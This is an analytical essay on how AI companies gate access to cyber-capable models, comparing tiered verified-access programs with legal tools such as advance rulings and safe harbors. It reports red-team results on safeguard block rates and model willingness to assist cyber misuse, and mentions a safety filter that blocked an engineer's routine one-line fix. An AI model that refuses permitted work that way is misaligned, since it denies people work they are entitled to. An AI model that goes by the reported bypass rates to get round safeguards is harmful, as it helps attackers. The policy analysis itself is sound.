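Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote the CIA's intelligence estimates, discovered in 1951 how badly words can convey odds. His office had reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year. When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

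Defining probability terms helps less than we might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. In experiments published in 2009 by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, people who read sentences from IPCC reports tended to interpret such terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

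Tax experts use phrases for odds professionally and still disagree on the numbers. One Wood LLP article equates "reasonable basis" with roughly a one in three chance, but the firm's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* puts it at 20% or 25%. A developer had much less information for interpreting OpenAI's old label "sometimes" than a tax lawyer has for interpreting "reasonable basis."

If Kent's colleagues had been deciding whether to build the $60,000 tool, the same phrase would have led some to start work and others to drop it. An AI company can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the count, such as "we approved 156 of the 200 plans like this that we reviewed last year". Unlike "78%" alone, the count also shows how many cases the figure is based on.

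### Who answers for a wrong forecast

Tax advisers can be penalized for being too generous. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, a preparer who knew or should have known that a position was unreasonable can owe the greater of $1,000 or half the income from preparing the return. If the preparer was willful or reckless, the penalty is the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income. A preparer who charged $40,000 for a return could therefore owe $20,000, or $30,000 for willful or reckless conduct. Preparers who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith are exempt.

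These penalties give advisers a reason to resist clients who want a stronger opinion. But they depend on whether the position was reasonable, not on whether the adviser's forecasts come true as often as predicted. An adviser whose "should" opinions held up only half the time might never pay a penalty, as long as each position had enough support to be reasonable.

An AI company's position would be different because it would be forecasting its own decisions. A firm that spent $60,000 after reading "80%" and then got a refusal might argue that the company had misled it. The refusal alone would be poor evidence, since one in five such plans should be refused. The company's records would be better evidence. They would support the firm's claim if the company had been approving only half of these plans when it published the figure, and they would support the company's defense if the approval rate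 had been close to 80%.

The company's lawyers may still prefer that it not publish odds, because a vague policy gives people much less to quote against it in court. Odds for each type of plan could help a rejected applicant show that the company had treated it differently from similar firms. They could also help the victim of an attack argue that the company approved a kind of tool too readily.

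## Can honest applicants be told more than people who mean to cheat?

A gatekeeper would prefer to give honest applicants more guidance than it gives cheats. But everyone can see published odds, and everyone gets the truthful hints in Cohen and colleagues' model of a bank.

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) imagined a society where the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms. Lawmakers send the public "conduct rules" about how to behave, and send officials "decision rules" about how to judge those who misbehave. He called this acoustic separation.

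His main example is duress, where someone commits a crime because of a threat. If the public knows that the law excuses such people, some may give in to threats they could have resisted. If the law doesn't excuse them, judges must punish people for yielding to pressure that the judges might have yielded to themselves. In the soundproof society, lawmakers can tell the public that crime is always punished and tell judges to be merciful. Defendants who are spared are unlikely to complain, since they are treated better than they expected.

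Dan-Cohen thought real legal systems partly achieve this, because most people never read what judges write. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges could announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while excusing some ignorant defendants in language only lawyers understand. Vague statutes can have a similar effect. If a legislature bans something in broad terms, people also avoid similar conduct, and courts can acquit anyone who did only the similar thing.

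### When the second message leaks

Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replied that when a court publishes a decision excusing people in some situation, the public immediately learns of the excuse. Some people will then pretend to be in that situation, and others who really are in it will try less hard to resist temptation. Dan-Cohen's answer was that mainly professionals read the decisions in law libraries. But professionals can tell their clients, so people who can afford lawyers learn both sets of rules.

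Keeping the decision rules secret may not help for long. Dan-Cohen conceded in a footnote that people might guess them from the pattern of outcomes. An AI company makes far more decisions than a criminal court, and its customers compare notes on public forums, so its private instructions would be easier to guess, even without a leak like Facebook's.

Singer also thought the arrangement unjust. He compared it to the Soviet ban on "parasitism", which was vague enough to frighten people away from many activities, while the courts left some of their decisions unpublished. Dan-Cohen said he was not endorsing acoustic separation. He concluded that it was compatible with the rule of law, but that this only exposed a moral dilemma. The objection seems stronger against a company that tells paying customers it forbids something its reviewers routinely approve. When Anthropic hid a limit on Fable 5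 from its users, it kept this up for only about a day.

AI companies face a more basic problem with acoustic separation. It suits excuses such as duress, because lawmakers don't want anyone to count on being excused when planning a crime. But an AI company does want the four-person firm to plan on building a safe security tool. If the public message is strict and the leniency is secret, the firm obeys the message and never applies. The leniency then goes to people who ignored the message, rather than to the firm that should have received it.

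A case Singer discusses suggests a better method. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), a California court let prisoners argue that they had escaped to avoid an attack, but only if they met five conditions, including giving themselves up immediately afterwards. This condition works even if every prisoner knows about it, because someone who used a threat as a pretext for escaping doesn't want to go back. Singer objected that a genuine victim might also be afraid to go back, because the authorities could return him to the same prison.

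### Asking before acting

Advance rulings give each applicant a private test of this kind. To get an answer, she must describe her plan to the body that could punish her for it. American regulators have used two forms of advance ruling for decades.

A company that is unsure whether a plan would break securities law can describe it to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the staff are satisfied, they send a no-action letter saying they won't recommend enforcement action. The IRS gives taxpayers private letter rulings on how the law applies to a particular transaction.

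| | SEC no-action letter | IRS private letter ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Anyone with a specific plan | A taxpayer with a specific transaction |
| What the public sees | The request and the reply, after a delay of up to 120 days if the applicant needs one | The ruling, without names or identifying details |
| Who may rely on it | The applicant, though it states only the staff's position | The applicant, against the IRS |
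| Official fee | None | $38,000 as standard in 2024, and much less for small taxpayers |
| Usual wait | From weeks to many months | Often about six months |

Both answers protect the applicant only if she described the facts accurately and then did what she described. A cheat must therefore either lie and get no protection or warn the regulator by telling the truth. Testing how far the rules stretch is also risky at the IRS. The IRS normally tells a taxpayer when it is about to rule against her and lets her withdraw the request, but it may then inform the officials who examine her returns.

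When a regulator publishes its answers, people other than the applicant can use them. Other companies' lawyers study no-action letters closely, although the letters don't formally protect their clients. Other taxpayers can't cite a private letter ruling as precedent, but it counts toward the "substantial authority" that protects them from penalties. Cheats can read these documents too, but they learn only how the regulator treated one set of facts, which usually helps them less than a general formula would.

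The fee matters a lot to small applicants. In the original example, the four-person firm spends $30,000 for an 80% chance at $100,000, so it expects to gain $50,000 if it builds first and finds out later. If it could get a definite answer before building, it would expect to gain 0.8 × $70,000, or $56,000, so the answer is worth $6,000. The answer is worth most, $21,000, when the chance is 30% and the firm would only break even without it, so the firm would never pay $38,000 for an answer.

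Advance rulings suit people with unusual plans, because an official reads the plan instead of looking for a matching category. But officials can refuse to answer. The IRS publishes lists of subjects on which it won't rule, and both agencies generally turn away hypothetical questions. Officials may also be more cautious than the law requires, as Baker and Raskolnikov assume in their model of pre-approval. And a ruling that took six months would be of little use to a developer if the AI company had replaced its model by then.

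### Safe harbors

A gatekeeper can avoid answering applicants one by one by declaring a narrow range of actions permitted and judging everything else by a general standard. Lawyers call this range a safe harbor. For example, American companies can sell securities without registering them if the sale involves no "public offering", a phrase the statute doesn't define. Under an SEC rule, a sale qualifies if the company doesn't advertise, sells to no more than 35 investors who don't meet certain wealth or professional tests, and satisfies some further conditions. A company that misses one of these conditions can still argue that its sale wasn't public.

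People can do the least that a safe harbor requires, as they can with any exact rule. The SEC anticipated this and denies protection to a company that complies technically as part of a scheme to evade registration. That exception makes the rule a little vaguer, but mainly for companies that are trying to evade it.

The routine security work that Anthropic allows without special approval is a similar safe harbor. A cheat gains little from it because the work is mostly harmless. But honest users can rely on a safe harbor only to the extent that the filter enforces it correctly, and Claude's safeguards stopped the engineer during a one-line fix.

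In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for people who test AI systems for flaws. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers worked in good faith and followed rules for reporting what they found. This would help researchers whose methods look like misuse. Someone would still have to decide who was acting in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues suggested giving part of that job to independent reviewers such as universities.

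A safe harbor distinguishes between kinds of conduct rather than kinds of people. It doesn't directly help someone whose plan falls outside it, and it can leave her worse off if she wrongly assumes that everything outside it is forbidden.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Verified-access programs check who applicants are as well as what they plan to do. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged its Cyber Verification Program with Project Glasswing, which had given the defenders of critical software access to its strongest models. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, so shutting out honest defenders would do real harm.

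The merged program has three tiers, and Anthropic had set these terms by early December.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
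| What they must show | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Also evidence of skill and a track record, background checks, tighter security | Also authority to test such systems, and why the Red Team tier isn't enough |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable models but differ in how much the safeguards block. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier.

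The evidence required for the Red Team tier depends on the applicant. An established testing firm can show a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic warns that matching one of its descriptions doesn't guarantee approval.

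Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic tested whether the tiers work differently in practice. On a set of simulated multi-stage attacks, its safeguards blocked the generally available model at the first prompt every time. They blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense access and none under Red Team access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. This is good evidence that the tiers separate kinds of work, but it doesn't show whether the right people are in each tier, since an attacker who got Red Team access would have the same 34 successes.

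### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify their identity, while companies request access for a team. SecurityBrief reported that the program was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and that the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work.

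OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes an organization's answers on the application form part of its contract. An applicant that misdescribes its work to get in therefore gives OpenAI a reason to remove it later, just as a taxpayer who misstates the facts gives the IRS a reason to revoke a private letter ruling.

Neither company appears to publish an approval rate. An applicant can't judge her chances from a total of several thousand verified people without knowing how many applied. Anthropic's target times for decisions are more useful, though it doesn't publish actual review times. By December it had replaced its single target of seven business days with separate targets and said that Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

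### Why proof can separate people

Economists call this kind of arrangement screening. It works when the proof costs honest applicants much less than it costs cheats. Suppose access is worth $30,000 to any applicant. An established testing firm already has certificates and clients, so applying costs it $2,000 in staff time. A criminal would have to spend $40,000 on a front company with certified testers and a plausible history. Only the testing firm applies, even though both have read the requirements.

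A criminal who expects to extort $1 million would pay the $40,000, so screening is weakest against the most ambitious attackers. They could also steal an approved member's account. The risk of theft explains some of the conditions unrelated to an applicant's honesty, such as replacing access keys every seven days and, for the higher tiers, using only devices that the organization controls.

An honest start-up founded last month has no history either. It faces nearly the same costs as the criminal, so the same requirements keep it out.

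Screening also can't detect someone who is honest when she applies but later decides to cheat. So Anthropic monitors members and can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A member therefore knows fairly clearly what her tier allows, but some of the old uncertainty about sanctions returns after she joins.

### What honest people give up

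Individuals who join Anthropic's program must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 objected to this. Van de Meer applied in September at no charge and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence. That was easy for someone with a blog going back to 2003, but a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym would have to give up her anonymity, at least to Anthropic. The usual reply is that most users never need the program. An identity check proves only who somebody is, so its main value is that a person who has given her name has more to lose if she cheats.

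Privacy is a greater concern for companies. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. A security tester's requests may describe a client's unrepaired weaknesses, so a stored copy would be valuable to a thief. When van de Meer applied, the program excluded organizations with zero retention. Since October, those with an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models have been able to keep zero retention for internal work. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may also restrict some capabilities where it can't see how customers use them.

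LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program's terms as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. A company probably couldn't drop the surveillance entirely, because screening applicants misses some who mean to cheat. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the records in cloud storage that they control, but this option wasn't yet generally available in early December.

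Delay costs some applicants more than others. If the four-person firm pays $5,000 a week in salaries and has no other work, a two-week review costs it $10,000, and more if the review runs late. A large bank can put its staff on something else. Anthropic reduces the cost of delay by giving an applicant any lower tier she qualifies for while it considers the rest.

Large firms have other advantages too. They are more likely to have an annual report with a cybersecurity section or a bug bounty program, both of which count as evidence for an in-house team. Early members of OpenAI's expanded program included Bank of America, BlackRock and Citi. Futurum Group's *Ridge Security's Entry into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* argues that admission is becoming a meaningful selling point. If so, a competent firm that is still waiting could lose business to one that has already been admitted. However,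 Anthropic opened the Defense tier to individuals, regional hospitals and small utilities, and created a route into the Red Team tier for small testing firms.

The engineer raises the most serious objection, which is that cheats can use an unfiltered model instead. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested models on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

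These figures measure how willing a model is to help, and a willing model may still be bad at breaking into networks. But if the free models became as capable as the vetted ones, the programs would be just as much trouble for honest people and would stop very few attacks.

### People who fit no category

In October Anthropic wasn't accepting applications for products like the four-person firm's testing tool. By December it was accepting some, provided the product was defensive, Anthropic could retain the data, and customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. The firm would first need approval for internal use and then a separate approval for the product, with a target of about one week.

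Its tool may still fall under two tiers. Products may use the Defense tier, which covers checking whether vulnerabilities are real, but not the Red Team tier, which covers break-in testing. A program that confirms a flaw by attacking it arguably does both, so the firm can't tell from the published terms whether to apply.

The firm could still apply as a managed service if its own staff ran the tool and gave customers a finished report. That business would be slower and less profitable, but the firm would be adapting to the rule without gaming it, because misuse is harder when no customer controls the tool.

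Other applicants have no fallback. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and an honest firm can do little about its country's laws. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends this mainly for those with stronger evidence or changed circumstances. A cheat could use this rule to submit dozens of versions a year, though each would go to the company that had rejected the others.

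An earlier OpenAI policy invited anyone who thought a forbidden use should be permitted to submit a "usage policy update request", according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies*. The November 2026 policy has no such invitation, only the exceptions for partners, which OpenAI limits to the approved use and conditions. A large company with an account manager can probably find out how to become a partner. A lone researcher can appeal if she thinks OpenAI has enforced its policy wrongly, but she has no obvious way to ask OpenAI to allow a project that the policy clearly forbids.
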